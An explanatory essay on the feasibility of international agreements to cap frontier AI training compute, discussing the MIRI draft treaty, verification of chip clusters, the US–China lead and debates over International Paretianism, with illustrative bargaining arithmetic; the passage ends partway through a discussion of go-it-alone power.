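# Feasibility constraints on international agreements to limit frontier AI development

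## What would a limit on frontier AI ask of states, and why does their consent matter?

An international agreement to limit frontier AI development would commit states to forbid the training of AI models above an agreed size. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, nearly all of them in the United States and China, so those two countries are the main frontier states. No such agreement is in force. Several drafts exist, and people disagree about whether adopting one would make the world better off. Feasibility constraints are a separate issue. They are the limits on which agreements states can reach and keep, whatever the merits of the text. They arise here because a treaty binds only the states that accept it, and this one would burden some states much more than others.

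One of the fullest drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build AI far smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes them more briefly.

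### Training compute and why the drafts regulate it

To train a model, a developer uses a large number of chips to adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP). A compute cap is a rule that forbids training runs above a stated total, and the total is a simple product:

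training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak in use × seconds of running time

The drafts tend to count chips in "H100-equivalents", after an NVIDIA chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second at a common level of numerical precision. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming the chips use a lower precision, which doubles their peak speed, and run at half of that peak. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

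Compute is a proxy for a model's abilities. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can predict them with confidence before training. Developers can estimate compute before a run starts, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that whoever operates or monitors the computing facility may be able to verify the figure from outside. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favors compute limits because they let governments act before uncontrollable abilities emerge.

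Acting early matters because a finished model is much harder to control than a training run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. Its developer can copy it like any other file, and no known method lets a state prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. The chips, by contrast, are expensive physical objects with a very narrow supply chain. NVIDIA designs the large majority of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates about 90% of the most advanced logic chips inside them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed to fabricate those logic chips.

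Compute has well-known weaknesses as a proxy: it is a weak guide to how widely people will use a model or for what, and different types of model need very different amounts. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year. Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual reduction, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. An ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years at the threefold rate, or in about thirteen months at the sixtyfold rate. A cap therefore has to come down over time, or the agreement has to slow research on better algorithms, and the MIRI draft provides for both.

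Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds remain a useful first screen but do not govern what happens after training. Barnett's partial answer is that dangerous amounts of such computation may also need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

Compute thresholds already appear in law. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to models above a threshold, as did a former US executive order, but neither bans those models. Both rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A regulator may be able to accept this from a company under its jurisdiction, but rival governments are unlikely to accept it from each other, which is why the treaty drafts require much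 more than self-reporting.

### What the MIRI draft would require

The draft sets three thresholds for training compute. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs prior approval and monitoring. Above 10^23 FLOP, the draft bans post-training, which covers further training of a finished model, including any new training of models that existed before the agreement. Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans all training. The table compares these figures with estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

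| Training compute (FLOP) | Limit or model | Multiple of the draft's cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins | 0.01 |
| 10^23 | Ban on post-training | 0.1 |
| 10^24 | Ban on all training (the cap) | 1 |
| 4.0 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 21 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 | GPT-5 (August 2025), speculative | 66 |
| 5.0 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (July 2025), speculative | 500 |

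In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run and estimated that frontier training compute was growing roughly fivefold a year. The largest run may well have used more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, since Epoch's late-2025 table has no compute figure for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and Epoch sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores when developers disclose too little.

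Even so, the MIRI cap sits far below current practice. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded it by mid-2025, and they chose that level as a buffer against better algorithms. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023) also proposes 10^24, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026) compares strict caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. A cap of 10^27 would not forbid any publicly known training run, but if training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach it about five months after a run of Grok 4's size. The level of the cap therefore determines whether states give up something their companies already do or something those companies expect to do soon.

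Most of the MIRI draft treaty concerns how to check that states comply with its limits. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would have to find every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory, so the requirement would reach well beyond the large AI companies. States would file a register of these clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of a new international technical body. Owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models on them.

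Inspection inside these facilities would be continuous, partly because, given the three-hour figure above, occasional visits could easily miss a forbidden run. The draft mentions resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. If inspectors cannot use such methods to confirm that chips are free of forbidden work, the operator must switch the chips off. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must hand over its training code, give the technical body supervised access to its data, and obtain written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either government could therefore block a medium-sized training run in any country, including the other's.

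The draft also requires monitoring of chip factories, restricts research that would raise general AI abilities or undermine verification, and denies AI chips to non-members. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the system by consensus.

### How a state becomes bound

These are heavy obligations, and a state takes them on only by its own act. Miotti's draft follows the usual sequence. Governments negotiate a text and then sign it, which signals that they intend to join. Each then ratifies, meaning that it gives formal and final consent under its own constitution and deposits a document to that effect, in this case with the UN Secretary-General. In the United States, ratification of a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present, so a president who has signed may still fail to deliver. Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after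 the second ratification. Any two states could bring it into force, including two with no AI industry at all, and it would then bind nobody whose conduct matters. (The fifteen articles in MIRI's summary include no procedure for signature or ratification.)

No international legislature can impose a treaty on states that decline it. The UN Security Council comes closest, because it can order sanctions or authorise force. But the United States and China are both permanent members, so each can veto any Council order it opposes.

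The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, yet even states without a UN Security Council veto have acquired nuclear weapons despite it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three acquired the weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew, and continued its programme under UN sanctions. If pressure could not stop North Korea, it is hard to see what would stop a state leading in frontier AI.

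Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the Security Council and other economically or militarily strong countries will join only if the agreement fits their security and economic interests. They also judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They think this could change if leaders come to share their view of the risk, but they offer that more as a hope than a forecast.

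### When a state has reason to accept

Economists and political theorists have a small vocabulary for this situation. A state's outside option is what it expects if it refuses or leaves the agreement, given what the others would then do. Its participation constraint is the condition that it expects to do at least as well inside:

value of joining + any payment received ≥ value of the outside option

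A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to join and then to keep, even though no higher authority compels it to.

Suppose three states are considering a compute cap. Compared with having no agreement, the cap is worth +30 to state A, +10 to state B and −8 to state C, in a common unit. A might fear an AI catastrophe more than the others do, and C might have counted on AI for its future growth. The total gain is +32, but the cap is not a Pareto improvement because C loses. If C can keep the status quo by refusing, its outside option is worth 0, so it will refuse however large the total gain is, because it receives none of that gain.

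A payment can change that. If A gives C 8 units, the outcomes become +22, +10 and 0. C no longer loses, and the package as a whole is a Pareto improvement. (At exactly 8, C is indifferent, so in practice A would offer a little more.)

A and B could instead make refusal worse for C. If they credibly threaten trade restrictions that would make C lose 12 units, C will join, because it would lose only 8 under the treaty. Its participation constraint holds, but it ends up 8 units worse off than if nobody had proposed the cap. The dispute over International Paretianism is about whether a treaty can rest on such terms. Under this principle, from the legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach, a viable treaty must leave no state party worse off.

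The value of the outside option can also rise. If A and B would go ahead without C, and C would gain some of the added safety without limiting its own AI development, refusing might be worth +3 to C. C would then need a payment of 11 to join, because −8 + 11 = 3. Any estimate of what a state will accept therefore depends on an assumption about what the other states will do if it refuses.

A state that joins can also reconsider at any later date. Both drafts let a party leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula common in arms control. Miotti's draft requires six months' notice. The MIRI draft requires twelve, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters. That clause would make leaving much less attractive if states obeyed it, but a government that wants to leave in order to build advanced AI has a strong reason to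 disobey. The other members would then have to rely again on the kinds of pressure that failed with North Korea.

The values in the example can also change. A's +30 assumes that the others comply. If A suspects that B is training in secret, the cap may have a negative value for A, because A would have stopped while its rival continued. Barnett similarly predicts that states will probably agree to prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their geopolitical rivals are doing the same. Inspections can provide that confidence, so they add to the benefits of an agreement as well as its costs.

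### The American lead

How well the United States and China, the two main frontier states, would fare without an agreement depends largely on who is ahead and by how much. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months (range four to 14). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) is not a neutral judge, but it similarly estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

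Other reports suggest a smaller gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the top US and Chinese models 2.7% apart in performance, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, DW (2026) described China as only a few months behind. However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier systems on cyber tasks.

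These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a percentage compares scores on one date, while a lag measures how many months the follower takes to reach a level the leader has already passed. The lag is more useful for a treaty because it roughly indicates how long the United States could stop on its own before a rival caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate this at around six months. If they are right, the United States cannot gain much safety by acting alone and needs China's consent to gain more.

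The same lead makes American consent harder to win. The MIRI draft lists giving up the US technological lead among its own drawbacks, and a government that expects to stay ahead and profit from it will see much to gain from staying out of an agreement. China has less of a lead to protect, but it would have to trust that the United States had stopped and give up the chance of overtaking it.

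## Must a treaty leave every party better off?

International Paretianism requires a treaty to benefit at least one state and leave no state party worse off. The dispute over this principle began in climate policy, where cutting emissions helps some countries much more than others and the costs also differ. Posner and Weisbach, law professors at the University of Chicago, proposed the principle in their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice* and named it after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Several philosophers objected, and Posner and Weisbach (2013) replied with a fuller defence in *International Paretianism*.

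### The argument from consent

The argument is that states act to advance their interests as they perceive them, and that a treaty needs their consent. A state that expects a treaty to make it worse off than it is now will therefore refuse, and the treaty will fail if it depends on that state. In Posner's *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*, the test is whether every state does better "by its own lights" than it would without a treaty.

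The test depends on each government's own view of its interests, even if that view is mistaken. A compute cap might save a country from a catastrophe and still fail the test because its leaders do not expect the catastrophe. Scher and colleagues were describing perceived interests when they judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

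Posner and Weisbach base their claim about states' motives on the record of past treaties. Most treaties deal with routine exchanges such as extradition, taxation, embassies and trade, in which each government gets something for its citizens. Most international institutions let members block decisions, opt out of them or ignore them with little consequence. Posner and Weisbach argue that human rights treaties are no exception, although they seem to ask governments to accept limits for the sake of principle. On their account, liberal democracies mostly had nothing to change, and exempted themselves from provisions that would have required change. New democratic governments joined to lock in rights at home. Authoritarian governments signed because they were bribed or threatened, and then mostly ignored the treaties.

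The authoritarian governments are an awkward example for Posner and Weisbach. A government that signs under threat may well be worse off than it was before the threat. It passes their test only if one compares signing with the punishment for not signing, whereas their definition compares signing with the status quo.

### What the principle rules out

Posner and Weisbach believe that their principle rules out nearly all the major proposals for a climate treaty. These proposals would make rich countries pay for past emissions, redistribute wealth to poor countries, or give every person an equal right to emit. The ethicist Peter Singer, for example, would allocate equal rights using UN population projections to 2050. According to Williston's (2016) review of *Debating Climate Ethics*, in which Weisbach debates the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, Weisbach objects that this proposal is utopian because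 rich countries would have to transfer vast sums to poor ones.

Posner and Weisbach also accuse their opponents of inconsistency. People who want equal emission rights say that common resources belong equally to everyone. Yet they do not propose that states share the natural resources inside their borders, presumably because they know no state would agree. Writers on international relations similarly dismiss world government as unrealistic and then recommend courts and federations that are almost as ambitious. If both groups already accept some limits on what states will do, they should specify those limits and apply them consistently.

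The principle does allow a treaty to compensate states that would otherwise lose, and this makes it less restrictive than it first appears. Let *g* be a state's gain or loss from the treaty before any payment, and *p* the payment it receives, which is negative if it pays. The principle requires that:

*g* + *p* ≥ 0 for every party, and *g* + *p* > 0 for at least one

Payments between the parties add up to zero, so some set of payments can meet this requirement if and only if the parties' gains and losses add up to more than zero. Posner and Weisbach call that total the surplus. In the earlier example of states A, B and C, the surplus is 30 + 10 − 8 = 32. A payment of 8 to C leaves all of the surplus with A and B, and a payment near 40 gives almost all of it to C. Every payment in between satisfies the principle.

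Posner and Weisbach apply this reasoning to a hypothetical case in which the Indian public would reject any climate treaty that did not also redistribute wealth to India. If India demands less than the surplus, the other countries can meet its demand and still gain, so they will have to give it a larger share than they would like. If it demands more, no treaty is possible. Posner and Weisbach worry that moral arguments lead countries to demand more than the surplus, which is finite, because there is no obvious limit to what people might think others owe them for past wrongs.

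A self-interested state will presumably want as much of the surplus as it can get, so bargaining power rather than fairness would determine the division. Posner and Weisbach admit that they do not know whether this is correct. They suggest that voters may punish a government for accepting a loss but not for accepting a smaller gain than it could have got, which would give well-meaning leaders some room to agree to a fairer division.

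Posner and Weisbach would still keep redistribution out of the treaty. Rich countries already give some aid purely to benefit people in poor countries. Their term for the total value of this aid is the "altruism fund". If the fund is a fixed share of national income, a treaty that cuts emissions as cheaply as possible leaves rich countries with more money for aid, and poor countries gain from both the emissions cuts and the extra aid. This depends on donors spending that share of the savings on aid, which the treaty would not oblige them to do.

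### Why they call it a feasibility constraint

In economics, the Pareto principle is the ethical standard that any Pareto improvement among individuals is a good change. Few people think that every good policy must be a Pareto improvement. A vaccine that helps thousands but causes minor injuries to a few people is not one if nobody can identify and compensate the injured, yet most people would still want it.

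Posner and Weisbach compare International Paretianism to the participation constraint in economics and do not offer it as a standard of this kind. The principle concerns states, and a state can gain from a treaty that harms many of its citizens. A government that cares about only a small part of its population might sign a terrible treaty that satisfies the principle. Posner and Weisbach illustrate the principle with income tax. If a government asked people to report their income honestly, with no audits or penalties, many would conceal it. It would be better if everyone were honest, but a policy that relies on universal honesty is worse than one that gives people a reason to comply.

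Weisbach wrote in 2021 that the name "Paretianism" had been a mistake, because there was no clear correspondence between what a nation would do and what makes its people better off. With a compute cap, the two could differ in either direction. A government might accept a cap that leaves most of its citizens poorer because its officials put military security first. Or it might refuse a cap that would protect its citizens because AI companies and their investors, who have more influence, would lose from it. An estimate of a treaty's average effect on Americans is therefore weak evidence about American consent, which depends on how the president and the Senate see the treaty.

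The 2013 article also contains two different versions of the condition. In the first, a treaty must leave no state *party* worse off. In the second, it must make at least one member better off "while harming no other states", which seems to include states that stay out. The argument from consent supports only the first version, since a treaty does not need the consent of non-members. This would matter for the MIRI draft, which denies AI chips to states that do not join. Harm to those states might be unjust, but it would not by itself stop the members from signing.

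### Lefkowitz's defence

Lefkowitz (2023), in *Political Feasibility and a Global Climate Treaty*, defends the principle with fewer assumptions. He treats it as a principle of instrumental rationality, which is choosing effective means to one's ends, whatever they are. If a country's citizens have extremely limited altruism toward foreigners, a treaty that requires them to give up much of their wealth for foreigners does not serve their ends, and their government will not agree to it. Lefkowitz needs only the factual claim about altruism, not a theory of what is truly in a nation's interest.

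States' limited altruism probably matters less for a compute cap than for a climate treaty. An AI catastrophe would presumably harm the leading states along with everyone else, so the United States and China could have a selfish reason to accept a cap. They might still refuse because they doubt the danger or distrust each other. Limited altruism matters more for a country that expects little benefit from the added safety and would have to give up growth to make others safer.

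Lefkowitz answers two objections. The economic objection is that a climate treaty satisfying the principle is either impossible or does not require the payments from poor states to rich ones that the principle's supporters say it does. Budolfson (2021) sets out the reasoning in *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*. He attributes to Posner and Weisbach the view that vulnerable countries such as Tuvalu should pay rich, less vulnerable ones such as the United States to cut emissions. But RICE, a regional model of the world economy by the economist William Nordhaus, implies that the best global carbon tax would lower output in every region until nearly 2100. If so, there is no surplus to share among people alive now, and a poor country that paid a rich one would only increase its own loss.

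Governments might avoid this by moving wealth from richer future generations to the present, for example by saving less. But then nearly every country could compensate its present citizens out of its own future gains, without help from abroad. Budolfson mentions Russia and Canada as possible exceptions because they may be less vulnerable to warming.

The same difficulty could arise for a compute cap, because its burdens come early and its benefits come later, if at all. The table splits the three-state example into early and later effects, using numbers invented for illustration.

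| State | Near-term cost | Later gain in safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +40 | +30 |
| B | −10 | +20 | +10 |
| C | −10 | +2 | −8 |
| All three | −30 | +62 | +32 |

If governments count both columns, the surplus is 32 and payments can satisfy everyone. If they look only at the next few years, the three states together lose 30, and payments among them cannot change that total. If they can borrow against the later gains, A and B can cover their own costs, and only C needs help from abroad. Whether a treaty satisfies the principle therefore depends on how far ahead governments look. Lefkowitz notes that people may also differ in how much they will sacrifice for their own descendants, and suggests that they may sacrifice less if they expect future citizens to differ from them in race, religion or language.

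The other objection is that poor states will reject a treaty that makes them pay rich ones, because such a treaty ignores or worsens the injustice they have already suffered. No treaty would be acceptable to both if rich states would rather have no treaty than make real sacrifices, and poor states would rather have no treaty than one in which the rich make no such sacrifices.

Lefkowitz doubts that poor states would hold out in this way. His example is CAFTA, a trade agreement between the United States and several Central American countries. He accepts the view that the agreement ignored or worsened unjust American treatment of some of those countries, yet they all agreed to it. He calls a climate treaty of this kind exploitative, but thinks it might still leave the world less unjust than no treaty would.

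CAFTA shows that weaker states sometimes accept unfair terms, but not that they usually do. Posner and Weisbach themselves report that many developing states, including China, had said they would not join a climate treaty without redistribution. It is hard to know in advance which of these statements are bargaining positions, and even a government that is bluffing may struggle to back down after telling its public that the terms are an insult.

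### Mutual gain is neither enough nor always required

In *The Right to Sustainable Development versus International Paretianism* (2014), the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf finds a logical gap in Posner and Weisbach's case. On his reconstruction, they claim that a policy is feasible *only if* it serves the perceived interests of every state making it, observe that a treaty satisfying International Paretianism does this, and conclude that such a treaty is feasible. This does not follow, because they have shown only that the treaty meets one necessary condition. It might fail for other reasons, and there may be no feasible climate treaty at all.

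A treaty that would leave every state better off can still fail for other reasons. Budolfson points out that a state might reject a payment that would leave it better off in order to demand a larger one, especially if it knows that the others cannot proceed without it. States could also join and later threaten to leave unless they receive more. A compute cap that would benefit every state if all of them obeyed it could also fail because they mistrust one another. Posner and Weisbach describe their principle as only a "reasonable approximation" of feasibility, which leaves room for these cases. Showing that every state would gain from a compute cap therefore does not show that the cap is feasible.

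Budolfson also argues that a treaty can be feasible even if some parties lose from it, because whether joining serves a state's interest depends on what other states do. Suppose the members of a climate treaty agree to tax imports from countries that do not comply. A high-emitting country might lose from joining but lose even more from staying out. It would then join out of self-interest and still end up worse off than if nobody had proposed the treaty. State C was in this position when A and B threatened it with trade restrictions.

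This refutes the principle as a general claim, if the comparison is with the world before the treaty. How much that matters in practice depends on whether the threats are believable. Budolfson concedes that simple tariff schemes may fail because the target would retaliate, making the threat too costly to carry out. He thinks combining treaty design and diplomacy more carefully could overcome this, but he presents that approach as more likely to work, not certain to.

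For frontier AI, a lot depends on who the target is. The United States and China together could probably put a small country with a few large data centres under great pressure. It is much harder to imagine anyone forcing either of them to accept a cap it expects to lose from, because both have nuclear weapons, large economies and many ways to retaliate. Posner and Weisbach make a related observation about international institutions: those with apparently strong powers rarely use them, except against the very weakest states. Their principle therefore looks close to correct for the two main frontier states and too strict for most others. (Even for the frontier states, refusal would not simply preserve the present situation, so it remains necessary to ask what they would compare the treaty with.)

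In *Pareto improvements and Feasible Climate Solutions*, Steele (2021) challenges the assumptions that supporters of the principle of International Paretianism make about the gains from coordinated action and about what "feasible" means. She concludes that the case for the principle is weaker than they suppose and that a wider range of climate solutions may count as feasible.

### Can a state have moral interests?

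One reply to Posner and Weisbach is that states care about more than money and safety. Posner and Weisbach agree that a state's interests can include ethical aims, and they cite the Western nations that rejected the international slave trade in the nineteenth century. Whether a particular state has such aims, and how strong they are, is a question of fact.

Moral aims and reputation then enter the calculation too. If C's citizens valued the safety of other countries at 5 units, C's loss from the cap would fall from 8 units to 3. If C also expected a refusal to damage its standing by 4 units, its outside option would fall by 4. With both effects, C would join without any payment, because it would lose 3 units by joining and 4 by refusing.

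Posner and Weisbach think these numbers are small in reality. In their reading of history, states define their interests mainly as wealth and security, and they do not expect Americans to take a much broader view because Americans "never have in the past". That "never" is too strong, given their own example of the slave trade. A more modest claim fits better with the aid rich states give, which is that these states show some altruism toward foreigners, but not much.

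The reply also makes the appeal to self-interest useless for predicting which treaties states will join. In a 2021 contribution to a symposium on his book with Weisbach, Gardiner observes that if even a belief in the rights of animals and trees can count as part of someone's self-interest, then anything can. The claim that states join only treaties that serve their interests would then be true, but only because it would mean that they join only the treaties they are willing to join.

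Posner and Weisbach avoid this by tying interests to wealth and security, and Lefkowitz by relying on a factual claim about altruism. Evidence could prove either version wrong, so neither is empty. Gardiner objects that people who argue this way do not keep to one definition of interests. They may begin with short-term economic interests, move to the interests of children and grandchildren, and end with the destiny of the nation over many generations. In his part of the 2016 book, for example, Weisbach argues that the self-interest of people alive today and their next two generations is enough to justify cutting emissions to near zero. But a government that took this view would need much less persuading than the one assumed in arguments about feasibility.

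Arguments about AI can easily do the same. Someone might say that the United States will never accept a compute cap because its companies would lose revenue, and someone else that it surely will because it has an interest in survival. Both appeal to American interests, but they make different predictions about what will influence the decision. It would be more useful to make a prediction that could turn out to be false, such as that the Senate will reject any cap that does not bind China equally. No vote could disprove the claim that the Senate will reject any cap contrary to American interests if one infers those interests from the vote.

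### Feasibility has degrees and can change

Posner and Weisbach mostly write as if a treaty were either feasible or not. Political philosophers often distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of physics, which nobody can overcome, from soft constraints, which make success less likely but may weaken over time. Public opinion, the make-up of the Senate and distrust between two governments are soft constraints. Some technical limits lie in between. For example, researchers might yet find a way for a state to prove that it has deleted a model.

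Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, define feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions". They think an assessment should compare the feasibility of different options in different contexts and consider what its audience has the power to do. Considering the audience's power helps with a dispute between Posner and the philosopher Simon Caney. As Posner reports it, Caney argues that if a government rejects a fair treaty because voters would punish the government for accepting it, the voters have a duty not to do so. Posner answers that voters recognise no such duty, so the treaty remains infeasible.

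Each of them could be right when speaking to a different audience. A Chinese diplomat has to take American public opinion more or less as given, but an American voter does not, and it would be odd for that voter to oppose a treaty because voters like them oppose it. Gardiner makes a similar point when he says "the feasible is political". As Williston explains it, he means that judgements of feasibility often conceal moral failures or protect the privileges of political elites.

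Degrees of feasibility also matter for Posner and Weisbach's advice to stop pursuing treaties that right past wrongs or redistribute wealth. Suppose a fair treaty would be worth 100 and has a 10% chance of adoption, while a less fair one would be worth 70 and has a 30% chance. The expected values are 10 and 21, so the less fair treaty is the better one to pursue if advocates must choose. If the fair treaty had a 25% chance, its expected value would be 25 and the choice would reverse. Posner and Weisbach give reasons to think the chance is very low, but they do not estimate it, and the failure of past proposals may partly reflect circumstances that can change.

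They accept that moral views may change and that there is room for imaginative scholarship about new institutions, but they ask for particular attention to feasibility when the aim is to create an institution in the immediate future. Proposals for a compute cap would usually have that aim. If frontier training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, it will be about 25 times larger in two years and 625 times larger in four. A change in public opinion that takes twenty years, though possible, might come too late to help. Opinion can also change quickly, for instance after a serious accident, and it may then be useful to have a treaty text ready, even one that seemed hopeless a year earlier.

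### The fairness objection

Under International Paretianism, the less a state cares about harm to others, the more it can demand for stopping that harm. A compute cap would cost C and a fourth state, D, 10 each and improve each state's own safety by 2, but D's citizens also value the safety of other countries at 5. D will join for a payment of 3, while C requires 8 because its citizens do not care what happens to anyone else. D also has a reason to hide its concern, since the other states cannot observe it directly and would pay more if they believed D had none.

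The philosopher John Broome objects that in climate agreements of this type, "Receivers in effect bribe emitters not to harm them" (quoted in Budolfson). He still thinks such an agreement could be better than continued inaction. Budolfson thinks it might be less unfair than Broome fears if rich people in the future paid, because they would probably be richer than the people who would otherwise pay today. That depends on whether governments can move costs to the future without cutting schools or pensions that poorer people will need.

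Williston objects to the starting point from which International Paretianism measures gains and losses. The United States became rich partly by burning fossil fuels, and requiring that no party end up worse off protects that wealth. The United States is also among the countries least vulnerable to climate change in the near term, so it has less to gain from a treaty and could ask for more in return. A state with a large lead in frontier AI could make a comparable demand. If its training runs put other countries at risk, those countries might have to pay it to stop, and a state that expected such payments would have a reason to begin dangerous runs.

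Posner and Weisbach reply that they assume only that the status quo will continue unless states agree to change it, not that it is legitimate. This fairly answers the charge that they approve of the present distribution of wealth, but it does not show that payments on such terms are just or settle whether a state should demand them.

Fairness can also affect whether a government agrees to a treaty. A government may reject terms that its public finds humiliating, even if the country would gain from them, and a treaty that seems fair may be easier to defend at home. Fair terms may also appeal to a country that cannot tell whether it will lead or trail in AI in ten years. It may prefer a rule that puts more of the burden on whoever is richest, since the rule would protect it if it fell behind. How much governments value this protection is an empirical question, as is how altruistic they are.

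Despite these objections, the participation constraint still applies: each state that the treaty depends on must consent, judging by its own view of its interests. For the United States and China, which others can hardly coerce, this is close to what Posner and Weisbach claimed. A weaker state may accept a cap that does it more harm than good because refusing would be even worse for it, so its signature would not show that the terms were just.

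## Better off compared with what?

Whether a treaty leaves a state better off depends on the baseline, meaning the situation with which one compares it. There are at least four candidates:

- the state's situation today;
- the future it can expect if nobody reaches an agreement;
- the future it can expect if others reach an agreement and it stays out, which is its outside option;
- a fair starting point, such as what it would have obtained by bargaining with the others on equal terms.

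Suppose state C has 10 today, on some scale that combines wealth and security. States A and B then agree on a compute cap and stop selling AI chips to non-members. C now gets 5 if it stays out and 7 if it joins. Because 7 is more than 5, C's participation constraint holds and it signs, even though it ends up 3 worse off than it is today.

For the other two baselines, suppose C would have had 6 if A and B had kept competing without a cap, and 9 if all three had bargained on equal terms.

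| Baseline | C's position there | Change if C joins and gets 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | −3 |
| No agreement | 6 | +1 |
| Others agree and C stays out | 5 | +2 |
| Equal bargaining | 9 | −2 |

The comparison with staying out helps predict whether C will sign, and the comparison with no agreement shows whether the cap benefits C overall. C's voters will probably compare the deal mostly with what they have today, and if C's diplomats complain of unfair treatment, they will have something like equal bargaining in mind. The results of these comparisons can also differ much more than they do here. If C would have had 12 without any agreement, the cap leaves it 5 worse off, but C still signs because staying out would be worse.

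### Today's situation or the future without a treaty

Posner and Weisbach define their principle by comparison with the status quo, which sounds like today's situation. But when they explain why a climate treaty could pass the test, they argue that humanity will be worse off in future without emissions cuts, so cutting emissions creates a surplus. That surplus exists only in comparison with a warmer future. For example, a country might have 100 today and expect to have 80 in a warmer world without a treaty, or 92 with one. The treaty would leave it 12 better off than in the warmer world, but 8 worse off than today.

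"Status quo" is best read as carrying on as at present, with whatever consequences follow. No treaty can preserve today's climate, so it would be odd to reject one for failing to do so. But the test then depends on a forecast that governments may disagree about. A state that wants compensation also has a reason to describe its future without a treaty as better than it expects.

Governments sometimes sign agreements mainly because they fear the alternative. In *The Intellectual Underpinnings of North American Economic Integration*, Whalley and Hamilton (2015) discuss the 1989 Canada–United States trade agreement and its successor with Mexico, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). On their account, the smaller countries wanted extra trade, but they also worried about American anti-dumping measures and, more broadly, that the United States might turn protectionist and threaten their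 access to its market. Such an agreement is partly insurance, and a government may be right to sign it even if doing so means giving up something it has today.

The same reasoning could make a costly compute cap attractive to a frontier state. Compared with today, a cap may look like a plain loss, since the state gives up some growth and military advantage that it could have had. But the alternative may be an accelerating race in which each side trains larger models with less caution because it fears falling behind. Suppose a government values its present position at 100. It expects an unrestricted race to leave it with 130 if things go well and 0 if there is a catastrophe, while a cap would leave it with 95 for certain. If it puts the probability of catastrophe at *p*, then:

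value of the race = 130 × (1 − *p*)

The cap is better whenever the race is worth less than 95, which happens when *p* is above about 27%. A government that puts the risk at 10% values the race at 117 and refuses the cap. One that puts the risk at 40% values the race at 78 and accepts the cap, even though it leaves that government 5 worse off than today.

The threshold also depends on how well the government expects to do in a race that ends safely. If it is ahead and expects 160, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed 41% before it prefers the cap. If it is behind and expects only 110, a risk of 14% is enough. The threshold is higher if the cap works imperfectly. With a 5% chance of catastrophe under the cap, the cap's value falls to about 90, and the government that expected 130 from a safe race prefers it only if the race carries a risk above about 31%. These figures are invented, and a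 real government would probably never write such a calculation down. But they illustrate why "a cap would make us poorer than we are now" is a weak argument against a cap. Calling the race dangerous is also a weak argument for a cap unless it comes with an estimate of the risk.

### How powerful states can remove the status quo

In the worked example, C would gladly keep its 10, but A and B have made that impossible. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber thinks this is common. In *Ruling the World*, he argues that states may join an arrangement voluntarily without all of them gaining from it. Some may lose heavily compared with before anyone cooperated. The losers stay because the states that benefit have "go-it-alone power", meaning they would often go on benefiting even if the losers left.

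The argument needs three conditions:

1. A and B gain from an agreement even without C.
2. Once A and B have gone ahead, C does better inside than outside.
3. C would have done better still if nobody had agreed to anything.

The first condition makes this different from a threat of tariffs or sanctions. A and B would go ahead for their own reasons, so C cannot hope that they are bluffing.

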